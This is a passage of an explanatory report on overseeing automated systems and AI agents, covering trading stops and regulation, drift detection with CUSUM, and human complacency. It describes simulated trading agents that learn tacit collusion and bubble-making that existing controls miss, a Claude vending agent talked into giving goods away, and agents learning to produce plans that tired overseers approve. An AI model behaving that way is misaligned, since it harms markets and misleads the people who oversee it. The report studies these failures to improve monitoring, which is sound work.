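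Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate price quotes. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the August losses, the agency's first under its market access rule.

### What each stop can catch

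Both failures call for several kinds of stop, because each kind misses something.

| Stop | Who applies it | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each order | The firm or its broker | The price and size of one order | Many small orders |
| Throttle | The firm | The number of messages or repeated executions | A position built up slowly |
| Position or capital limit | The firm or its broker | The total at risk | Falling prices on a permitted position |
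| Kill function | The firm | All its unfilled orders | Trades already made |
| Price band | The exchanges | Trades far from the recent price | A slow fall, because the band moves |
| Market-wide halt | The exchanges together | The market's fall in one day | A crash in a single share |

A *kill function* cancels a firm's unfilled orders in one step. If someone at Knight had cancelled all the orders and shut down the router after one minute, the firm would still have held about $150 million in unwanted shares, based on the average rate at which they accumulated. Somebody would then have had to sell or buy back those shares without disturbing the market further.

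US exchanges introduced *price bands* for individual shares after the Flash Crash. Shares in most large companies may trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The market-wide halts normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The market-wide halt in force in May 2010 was not triggered because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9% at its lowest point.

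### What the rules require

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, and covers their customers' trades as well as their own. As the SEC's order against Knight describes it, the rule requires controls that block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that exceed price or size limits, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule lets the firm choose the size of its limits and sets no specific time limit for alerts.

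The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, is more detailed. Its main requirements on automatic stops are these:

- **Before each order.** The firm must limit order prices, values and volumes, and the number of messages it sends. Every order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it, so the firm can't ignore pending orders.
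- **After repeated executions.** When a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on.
- **During trading.** Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithm, and their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.
- **In an emergency.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, and must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from.

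Firms must also set limits on a new algorithm's orders and positions before deploying it. Once a year, they must check that their systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This check addresses the kind of slowdown that affected Knight's monitoring screen. Companion rules, published on EUR-Lex, also set a five-second limit for exchanges' alerts.

Knight's router averaged almost 1,500 trades a second, so it could make about 7,400 trades in the five seconds before the alert and another 89,000 if a person then took a minute to respond. At Knight's average loss per trade, those trades would lose about $11 million. That is far less than the $460 million Knight lost, but a limit that blocks orders automatically would have kept the loss much smaller.

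In February 2026 ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing on how national supervisors should apply these rules. The briefing is not binding and supplements the existing requirements. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's analysis, reports that firms must use *hard blocks*, which stop an order outright, while *soft blocks*, which warn the trader, are only strongly recommended. It also reports that a firm that buys its algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Trading can also count as algorithmic, according to the analysis, when a person steps in before the order goes out, because the algorithm may already have set the price, size or timing.

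An accident in May 2022 shows why ESMA treats the two kinds of block differently. A Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped part of it, but the trader dismissed a warning about the rest, and an execution algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The algorithm was spreading the sale over the day, so the trader still had time to cancel most of it.

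### Do halts calm markets?

A halt gives people time to find out why prices are falling and gives buyers time to raise money. It also interrupts programs that respond to each other's trades. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash is the usual example, because the futures price began to recover straight afterwards.

The main argument against halts is that traders can anticipate them. Suppose trading stops for the day if prices fall by 7%, and they have already fallen by 6%. A fund that has to raise cash by the evening can't risk being locked in, so it sells now, even if it would have preferred to wait. If enough funds do the same, their selling causes the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

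China's experience in January 2016 fits this argument. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. On two of the first four trading days, prices fell 5%, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities then suspended the rules. In March 2020, by contrast, US markets hit the 7% limit on four days but did not reach the next limit, 13%, on any of them.

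Neither case settles the question, because halts occur only on days when prices are already falling fast, and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without one. But the differences between the designs should matter. The Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, and reaching the second closed the market for the day. The US limits were six points apart, and reaching the second would normally have stopped trading for only 15 minutes. A short pause gives people little reason to sell early, so the magnet effect is a weaker objection to a five-second stop than to a full-day closure. Such a short stop may not give people enough time to act, but it can still interrupt a loop between programs.

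### Trading agents that learn to hold back

None of these stops would detect agents that trade within their limits but have learned to keep everyone's profits high. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading agents could learn tacit collusion, as the simulated sellers in the pricing studies did. Their agents used the same basic method, Q-learning.

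In each period of the simulation, the agents know an asset's true value and decide how much to trade. Other traders buy and sell at random, some investors respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. An agent that trades heavily on its knowledge moves the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for the others. All the agents would earn more if they all traded less heavily.

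The agents learned to hold back, and at every level of random trading they earned profits between those of full competition and those of a perfect cartel. How they held back depended on the amount of random trading. When there was little, and many investors responded only to the price, the agents could infer from a large price move that another agent had traded heavily. They then traded heavily themselves for a time, which made the first agent's heavy trading unprofitable.

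When random trading was heavy, prices carried too little information for this to work. The agents instead abandoned aggressive strategies after bad luck. Suppose an aggressive strategy earns 10 on average, but random trades add or subtract 100. After a run of losses, the agent gives the strategy a low score and stops using it, so it never collects the results that would correct the score. A lucky run has no lasting effect, because the agent keeps using the strategy until its score falls back to 10. Cautious strategies survive because their results vary less. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

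An overseer who looks for retaliation would find it only when random trading is light. But the market becomes less liquid, and prices become less informative about the asset's value, whether random trading is light or heavy.

Dou and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Their agents needed between 20 million and about 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision a second during US trading hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500 years, though firms could train agents in advance. The agents also all used the same algorithm with the same settings. The researchers argue that real firms' agents may be similarly alike if they build on the same underlying models. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues themselves say that the agents have no agreement,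 communication or intent. As with the pricing studies, this dispute is about the definition of collusion.

### Planning agents and bubbles

A follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gives the agents the ability to plan, so they can take a loss now to gain later. The simulated market includes trend-following investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, if good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $110, the planning agents buy until the price reaches $120. The trend-following investors join in, and the agents sell to them before the price returns to $110. Each purchase follows real good news and could look reasonable on its own.

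This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price reaches $120, every agent has an incentive to sell before the others do, and if no large bubble forms, the others have no good way to punish an agent that stopped cooperating. The agents still learned to coordinate without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market much more fragile.

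Planning agents might also be able to exploit language-model agents. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, simulated a market of language-model agents and found that they expected recent price changes to continue, much as human traders do. The planning agents exploited this same habit, but in a different market, and nobody has yet shown them exploiting language-model agents.

All of this evidence comes from simulations. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't yet look for these effects in real markets. He considers the simulations credible because, unlike people in a laboratory, the algorithms don't know that they are in an experiment. But an algorithm that behaves the same way everywhere may still get different results in a real market, where rivals use other methods and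 conditions change before it has finished learning. Reinforcement learning is already in use in real markets, however. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it.

If planning agents did manipulate prices, existing controls could miss it. RTS 6 requires firms to screen their trading for manipulation, but allows the resulting alerts to arrive the next trading day. Each firm screens only the trades that pass through its own systems, while the pattern in the simulation comes from several agents acting together. Goldstein adds that regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent, which these agents don't need.

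### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have mostly responded by applying existing rules to AI. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* notes that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed firms' algorithmic trading controls in August 2025. According to CMS, ESMA used its 2026 briefing to ask firms to cover AI in their annual self-assessments and to say that algorithms should be explainable, a standard many AI tools may not meet. CMS adds that the EU's AI Act does not class trading as high-risk, so its obligations for trading are fairly light.

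Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reports broader warnings from the Financial Stability Board, the US brokerage regulator FINRA and Canada's banking supervisor, all of which had called AI a threat to financial stability. Their concerns included high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks, which are different problems from agents learning to coordinate.

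The economist Markus Brunnermeier wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* for the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers in August 2026. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. He recommends dividing markets so that some part of them preserves a human fallback. This would require enough people who still trade regularly, with enough money to take over in a crisis. Keeping them in business would be expensive if the agents trade better on ordinary days.

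## Detecting drift when results arrive late

Position limits and price bands stop an agent when a number gets too large, but they don't catch an agent whose results slowly get worse while it stays within every limit. To catch this, an overseer needs a drift detector, a program that compares recent data with earlier data and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. The most useful data for this comparison are the outcomes, which arrive last.

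### Three things that can change

| What changes | Insulin pump | Hotel pricing program | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The wearer starts working nights and eats at new hours | Guests start booking later than they used to | In the inputs, at once |
| The relation between action and outcome | During an infection, a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 35 mg/dL instead of 50 | A new hotel opens nearby, so the same price fills fewer rooms | In the outcomes, after the delay |
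| The agent's own behaviour | A software update makes the pump give larger corrections | The supplier retrains the program, and it sets higher prices for the same demand | In the agent's actions, if someone compares similar situations |

Drift can be a change in P(X), the probability of each input X, or in P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome Y given the input. Many researchers call a change in P(Y|X) *concept drift*. These changes can happen together. For example, an infection weakens insulin's effect and also raises glucose readings, so it shows in the inputs too.

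### Why watching the inputs is not enough

Inputs are available immediately, so most detectors that work without outcomes rely on them. With enough data, such a detector will find differences that don't matter. If it compares 500,000 records from last year with 500,000 from this year, a shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation is five standard errors, which is highly significant statistically even though the change is trivial. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant and none of the differences mattered in operation.

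In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) describe an experiment that produced both false alarms and a missed change. They trained a classifier on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental-health condition, and built a simulator that generated similar survey answers. In the simulator, they gradually halved the strength of the link between saying that mental health interferes with work and seeking treatment, while keeping the distribution of the inputs the same. The classifier's precision, the share of people it picked out who had sought treatment, fell from 78% to 69%.

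One monitor raised an alarm whenever any of the 22 inputs differed from its reference by more than a set amount. It did so at 14 of the 21 checks, although none of the inputs had really changed, because with 22 inputs at least one often differs by chance. The alarms also didn't track the fall in precision. One came when precision was still 78%, but none came at a later check when it was 68%. A second monitor, which examined the inputs together, never raised an alarm.

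Solozobov tested the same limit on real records with artificial changes added. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) used about 590,000 online payments. Its monitors always detected changes that affected the inputs and never detected a change only in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the other study, on 1.37 million loans, a change in that relation alone didn't alter the monitors' readings at all, because it affected only which loans went bad, and the monitors didn't use that information. This result confirms a logical limit but doesn't measure how often real changes leave the inputs untouched. Many real changes probably do affect the inputs, but fraudsters have a reason to make their payments look ordinary.

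### Adding up small deviations

Once outcomes arrive, the detector has to tell a lasting change from random variation. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when a single observation is more than three standard deviations from normal. That works for large changes but is slow for small ones, because each observation on its own looks unremarkable. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds the deviations up:

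S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the latest observation, measured in standard deviations above its normal average. The detector subtracts an allowance k from each observation and raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a threshold h. S can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results doesn't hide a later problem.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with a normal average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh observation, the average rises to about 56.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum develops like this:

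| Observation | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 49.8 | 52.5 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 55.7 | 57.2 |
| x | −0.03 | 0.50 | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| S | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.59 | 2.99 | 4.35 | 4.98 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at observation 12, the fifth after the change. The three-standard-deviation rule would have raised an alarm only for a value above 65, and no observation was close to that.

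When nothing is wrong, x averages 0, so the allowance lowers the sum by 0.5 per observation. After a shift of one standard deviation, x averages 1 and the sum rises by 0.5 per observation, so it reaches 5 from 0 after about ten observations. An allowance of half the shift the overseer wants to catch gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*.

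The average detection time for this shift is 10.4 observations, according to tables published by the software company SAS. The formula above detects only rises and gives a false alarm about every 931 observations. Overseers usually run a second sum to detect falls, which increases the false alarms to about one every 465 observations. The next table is for two sums and k = 0.5.

| Threshold h | Observations between false alarms | Observations to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Observations to detect a shift of 0.5 |
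|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 168 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 38 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 12.4 | 51 |

Raising h by one makes false alarms almost three times rarer, but it delays detection by two observations for the larger shift and by 10 to 13 for the smaller one. The three-standard-deviation rule would take 44 observations to catch the larger shift, but it is slightly faster than CUSUM for a shift of three standard deviations (2.0 observations against 2.6), so factories often use both.

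One false alarm every 465 observations adds up to many when one overseer watches many agents. A manufacturer that checks 10,000 pumps once a day would get about 22 false alarms a day. If five pumps a day began to drift, roughly one alarm in five would be genuine. Raising h to 6 would reduce the false alarms to about eight a day, but each real problem would last two days longer.

These figures assume observations are independent. A glucose reading closely resembles the one from five minutes earlier, so a CUSUM on raw readings would raise far more false alarms than the table indicates. Daily averages are closer to independent.

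### How long the harm continues

If results arrive d days late, the detector needs n observations, and observations come every τ days, the alarm comes about

d + n × τ

days after the change. The time to respond comes on top of that, and the total is the unverified period. For one observation a day and a shift of one standard deviation, the alarm comes after these times:

| Feedback delay | h = 5 | h = 3 |
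|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 6 days |
| 30 days | 40 days | 36 days |
| 1 year | 375 days | 371 days |

Setting h to 3 gives the overseer about eight times as many false alarms. That might be worthwhile when results arrive immediately, because it also shortens the period of harm by more than a third. When results arrive a year late, it shortens that period by about 1%, so the overseer would do better to look for earlier evidence.

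Lafrance and colleagues ran their simulation with outcomes that arrived at different times. The classifier assessed 300 people a day, each step covered 500 people, and a detector raised an alarm when precision fell more than five percentage points below its starting value.

| Outcomes arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| At once | Step 6 (about day 10) |
| After a week | Step 10 (about day 17) |
| After a month | None in 20 steps |
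| After a year | None in 20 steps |

The last two rows make the effect of the delay look larger than it is, because the simulation ended after about 33 days. A delay makes every alarm later by the length of the delay. With a month's delay, the first alarm would have come at about day 40, after 12,000 people, and with a year's delay, at about day 375. The alarm at step 6 was also partly luck, since precision recovered for the next three steps before it fell again.

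Lafrance and colleagues propose looking for weak points before deployment. They weakened one link at a time in the simulator and recorded when precision dropped below 70%. This happened when they weakened the link with work interference by about 35% (plausible range 21% to 44%). Halving the link with any of the four other inputs they tested did not push precision below 70%. These results would help an overseer decide which link to check most often, but only for changes that somebody thought to simulate.

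If outcomes take 30 days, those that arrive in the month after a repair come from decisions made before it, and the detector will keep raising alarms about a problem that may already be fixed. The overseer therefore has to sort outcomes by decision date and restart the sum with the first outcome of a decision made after the repair. If the repair may have failed, a *head start* helps. Starting the sum at half the threshold cuts the average detection time from 10.4 observations to 6.4, but makes false alarms slightly more frequent, with one every 430 observations instead of every 465.

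### Evidence that arrives before the outcome

Solozobov calls the wait for outcomes the *blind period* and lists seven kinds of evidence that may be available during it. Three of them are the inputs, the model's scores and the model's confidence. They reveal little about a change in the relation, because a model can stay confident while its predictions become wrong. The other four are more promising:

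- disagreement between models with different designs or training data
- complaints, manual reviews and decisions that staff overrule
- the first outcomes to arrive
- approximate outcomes from other sources, such as alerts from card networks

These ratings are Solozobov's own judgement, and the payments experiment tested only the inputs, scores and confidence.

To use the first outcomes, the overseer has to compare groups at the same age. Suppose a month's payments usually include 30 frauds, of which customers report 12 in the first week. If they report 18 in the first week for a newer month, the overseer can expect about 45 in total. This forecast is too high if customers are only reporting faster. Evidence that isn't used in the agent's reward is also safer, because an agent trained to raise a proxy can make the proxy stop predicting the outcome.

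Evidence can run out even without drift. Solozobov scores it from 0 to 1, based on how many outcomes have arrived, how old they are, how accurate the model is and how similar current cases are to earlier ones. In the payments data, the score after 60 days was 0.42 with no added drift, below the suggested minimum of 0.5, and 0.24 when the relation had changed. An overseer could not have seen that difference at the time, because it depends on accuracy, which cannot be measured without the missing outcomes. Another company might also choose different weights and thresholds.

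The most reliable remedy is to obtain some real outcomes early. A bank can fully investigate a random sample of payments instead of waiting for complaints, and an insulin pump wearer can take a fingerstick reading. These checks require money or effort, but even a small sample can reveal a change that input data alone would not.

### Slow change and moving baselines

Suppose a hotel's pricing agent raises its room rate by 0.5% a week, and an alarm goes off if the rate rises by more than 5% from one week to the next. The alarm never goes off, and after a year the rate is 30% higher. Comparing each week with the average of the previous four doesn't help, because the rate is then only about 1.25% above its baseline. In general, the gap that a moving baseline shows is about

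rate of drift × average age of the baseline

If the rate drifts by 0.5% a week, a moving baseline must be ten weeks old on average for the gap to reach 5%. A fixed baseline, such as the first week's rate, triggers the alarm in week 10. The price bands on US exchanges miss slow falls for the same reason as the weekly alarm, because their reference price also moves.

Noise makes drift harder to detect. Suppose weekly refunds also rise by 0.5% a week but fluctuate with a standard deviation of 5%. A 5% week-on-week alarm would go off in about a quarter of all weeks, so the overseer uses CUSUM with an allowance of k = 0.5 and a threshold of h = 5. Measured against a fixed reference, refunds rise by a tenth of a standard deviation each week. Without the fluctuations, the sum would start to grow after week 5 and pass the threshold in week 15, when refunds are up by about 8%. The fluctuations usually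 bring the alarm somewhat earlier. If the overseer instead compares refunds with the previous four weeks, they stay a quarter of a standard deviation above the baseline, which is less than the allowance. The alarm then takes about 140 weeks on average, even ignoring noise in the baseline, and by then refunds have doubled.

This may explain why sources disagree about CUSUM. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) says that such tests catch abrupt changes quickly but struggle with gradual ones, whereas JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the method for gradual drift. With a fixed reference, CUSUM catches gradual drift, but only after the drift exceeds the allowance.

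Fixed references go out of date. If ordinary inflation raises prices by 3% a year, an alarm set at 5% goes off after about 20 months even if nothing is wrong. In Solozobov's loan data, which cover 11 years, ordinary changes among borrowers eventually pushed the combined warning score to its maximum. After that, only the separate measurements behind the score could show new changes.

An adaptive reference is a compromise between a fixed reference from one site's own data and a fixed reference from all sites. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) compared several references in a simulation of four medical centres that used the same prediction model. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of drift that the detector caught. A fixed reference from each centre's own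 data did best, at 0.774. A reference that started with data from all the centres and gradually adapted to each one scored 0.743, and a fixed reference from all the centres scored 0.723. The standard deviations between runs were about 0.2, so the ranking is tentative.

The adaptive reference updated only when the detector had found no drift, to keep bad data out. This protects the reference from changes large enough to detect, but a change too slow to detect passes every check and becomes part of it. The simulation added distinct episodes of drift rather than a gradual trend, so it didn't test this weakness.

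People can cause the same problem by resetting the reference themselves. If the hotel's manager accepts the current rate as the new reference after each 5% alarm, the alarm goes off about every ten weeks, and after five resets the rate has risen 28%. An overseer can prevent this by also keeping the original reference and setting a second alarm on the total change from it.

### Faults that the loop hides

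A closed loop can make outcomes a poor guide to whether something is wrong. In a simple model, the outcome is

y = d − m × u

where d is what the outcome would be without the agent, u is the agent's effort, and m is the effect of one unit of effort. If the loop works well, it keeps y at its target, which means that

u = (d − target)/m

A change in d or m then hardly shows in the outcome. It shows in the effort.

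Suppose food and the wearer's metabolism would raise glucose by a total of 2,000 mg/dL over a day, and the pump has to offset all of it. If one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the pump delivers 40 units. Suppose also that the insulin's effect weakens by 1% a week, perhaps because the wearer is gaining weight.

| Week | 0 | 10 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one unit (mg/dL) | 50 | 45 | 40 |
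| Insulin per day (units) | 40 | 44 | 50 |
| Average glucose | On target | On target | On target |

Glucose has stayed steady while insulin use has risen by a quarter, so a detector that monitors only glucose misses the drift. If the pump can deliver at most 52 units a day, it reaches that limit after about 26 weeks, and glucose then starts to rise. Someone who sees only the glucose readings would think the problem was new, though it began half a year earlier. The MiniMed Flex's time limit on maximum delivery does respond to how much insulin the pump delivers, but only once delivery has reached its maximum.

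The wearer's records can also mislead anyone trying to estimate the insulin's strength from them. Insulin rose by 25% while glucose stayed the same, which could suggest that insulin has no effect. To measure the effect, someone would have to change the dose on purpose and see how glucose responds.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a similar loop in factories, where software uses the CUSUM alarm to correct the machine. In the example above, the alarm comes with an estimate that the average has risen to 55.19, so the software lowers the setting by 5.19. This returns the product almost to normal but doesn't remove whatever moved the average. If a part is wearing out, the software will keep making the same kind of correction, and the product will look fine after each one. The repeated corrections are evidence of the underlying problem, so an overseer should run a CUSUM on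 them too.

Effort is an imperfect warning sign because it also changes for good reasons. A growing child needs more insulin, and a pricing agent may need bigger discounts to fill a hotel in winter. Adjusting for known causes helps, for instance by tracking insulin per gram of carbohydrate, but that figure depends on how accurately the wearer counts carbohydrates.

Effort also gives little warning of a faulty sensor. If the sensor starts reading 20 mg/dL too low, the pump brings the reading back to its target, and the wearer's real glucose settles 20 mg/dL too high. The readings look normal, and insulin use falls only a little. Only a measurement from outside the loop, such as a fingerstick or a laboratory test, reveals the error.

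Retries can hide faults in language-model agents. An agent that retries every failed step may complete as many tasks as before, even if it now needs three attempts instead of one. The number of attempts would show the decline long before the completion rate does.

### Drift in the agent's own behaviour

Simple counts reveal some changes in behaviour. A weekly tally of actions would have shown that many agents in the online-shop simulation described earlier did less as the year went on. But overseers can't tell from a count alone whether the agent or its situation changed.

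An overseer can separate the two by giving the agent the same recorded situations every week and comparing its actions. A language model's answers vary between runs, so this takes many repetitions. If an agent normally grants a discount in 10% of the recorded requests, 400 runs give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a rise to 15%. The agent must also have its current memory during the test, because a fresh copy would behave as it did on its first day, even if months of conversations have changed the version in use.

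An agent's actions can stay the same while the reasons for them change. For example, a lending agent might keep refusing the same share of applicants but start basing its refusals on address instead of income. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a detector for banks. The detector converts an agent's written reasoning into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then measures how far recent reasoning has moved from examples the bank recorded when it approved the agent. The paper recommends at least 500 examples for the highest-risk agents.

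The number of false alarms depends heavily on how the bank sets the alarm threshold. One common method splits the approved examples in half and measures the difference between the halves. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, this method flagged roughly 90% of the highest-risk agents whose reasoning had not changed. The sample sizes were mismatched: an average of 25 examples varies more than an average of 250, so a threshold based on large samples is too strict for small ones. When Narayanan and Nagaraj calculated the threshold in the same way as the live measurement, the detector flagged every agent that had drifted and none of the others. However, both the agents and their drift were simulated, and the method assumes that an agent's written reasoning reflects what determines its actions.

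Records of real failures suggest that this kind of drift occurs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents and found accumulated behavioural drift in 56 of them (8%). A person took part in each exchange in 43 of these incidents, and the agent was working largely on its own in the other 13.

One of the 13 closely resembles the problem of small adjustments. A Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give things away. The agent set prices to zero, bought a live fish, and eventually went broke. A CUSUM on the profit from each sale, measured against the first few days, would probably have raised an alarm early, while comparing each day with the one before might not have.

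Wang and colleagues stress that their counts describe only reported incidents, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often agents drift. Someone has to notice an incident before it can be reported, and in 152 of the 695 incidents, an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. Slow drift is harder to notice than a deleted database, so incident records probably understate it.

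## How well people supervise slow automated processes

A drift detector's alarm helps only if someone responds to it sensibly. A person overseeing a slow process may miss a problem, notice it too late, or overcorrect.

Suppose a shop's ordering program starts to order 10% more than customers buy, and deliveries take four weeks. The manager may miss this because each order looks ordinary, or may notice only when the stockroom is full and four more weeks of excess goods are on the way. The manager may then cancel every order for a month and end up with empty shelves. Preventing one of these failures can make another worse. For example, an overseer who reacts to every deviation will miss fewer faults but will also adjust for random fluctuations, which makes a stable process less stable.

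### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

*Complacency* is the tendency to check an automated system less closely the longer it has worked well. It is partly reasonable, because checking can take a long time to find an error. If one price change in a thousand is wrong and each change takes a minute to review, finding one bad price takes nearly 17 hours on average. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had done well before. Some did this deliberately, while others realised it only after an obvious failure, such as a citation of an article that did not exist.

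Delayed feedback postpones that kind of reminder. If results take three months, a manager who stops checking today will see no consequences for at least three months, and by then skipping the checks will seem safe.

Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people the cases they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. People must also take over when the automation fails, but they no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice. Better automation therefore leaves them less prepared to take over. In a slow process, they also learn little from failures. If a pricing program fails twice a year, a manager gets only about ten chances to learn in five years, each months after the relevant decision.

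In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to language-model agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research linking long use of AI to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and lost skills. They also warn of a feedback loop in training, where tired overseers approve plans that are easy to skim, and agents learn to produce more such plans if developers treat approval as a sign of success.

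Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's studies, some of which examined tasks very different from supervising an agent. One measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, replying that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions and keep track of a changing plan.

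That reply is strongest for agents that produce text faster than anyone can read it. Someone who oversees one price change a day has time to read everything. But people who supervise slow processes still lose practice, and late feedback makes that loss worse.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the tests supplied with the task, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, which the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

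Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows that they were rarely idle.

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
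| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed one of the other two defects through a general check and the other by reading the code. They missed defects most often because their checks were too general. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

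Skill at the task mattered more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mostly because they chose better checks and read the evidence more accurately, though some of the gain may have come from practice. Their confidence hardly changed.

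An obvious failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

The 39% figure does not transfer to insulin or pricing, because the tasks were short, the stakes were low, and participants could have exposed each defect at once with the right test. No test run today can show next year's customer losses. The gap between confidence and accuracy probably does transfer, because slow processes offer even fewer chances to discover a mistake. Participants improved after feedback, but they saw their results within one session. The overseer of a slow process may wait months for results and so may take longer to improve.

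### Early checks taken as proof

Experienced developers rely heavily on tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Because agent-written code was hard to review, they took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The interviews show how developers describe their work but don't measure how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

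A passed test is a proxy measure, like a good first week of sales after a price rise. But a developer can run more tests immediately, while a manager who has raised a price may have no further check for months.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and have the chance to intervene in time. A pause button provides only part of this, since the user also has to know when to press it. They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones.

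In a slow process, the overseer also has to know how long pending effects last, since the pause button does not stop them.

These sources agree closely, but they are not all independent. Samir Passi co-wrote the position paper, the developer study and the Data & Society report. A separate team ran the experiment, and it is the stronger evidence that people miss faults while feeling sure they haven't missed any.

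### One warning among 711

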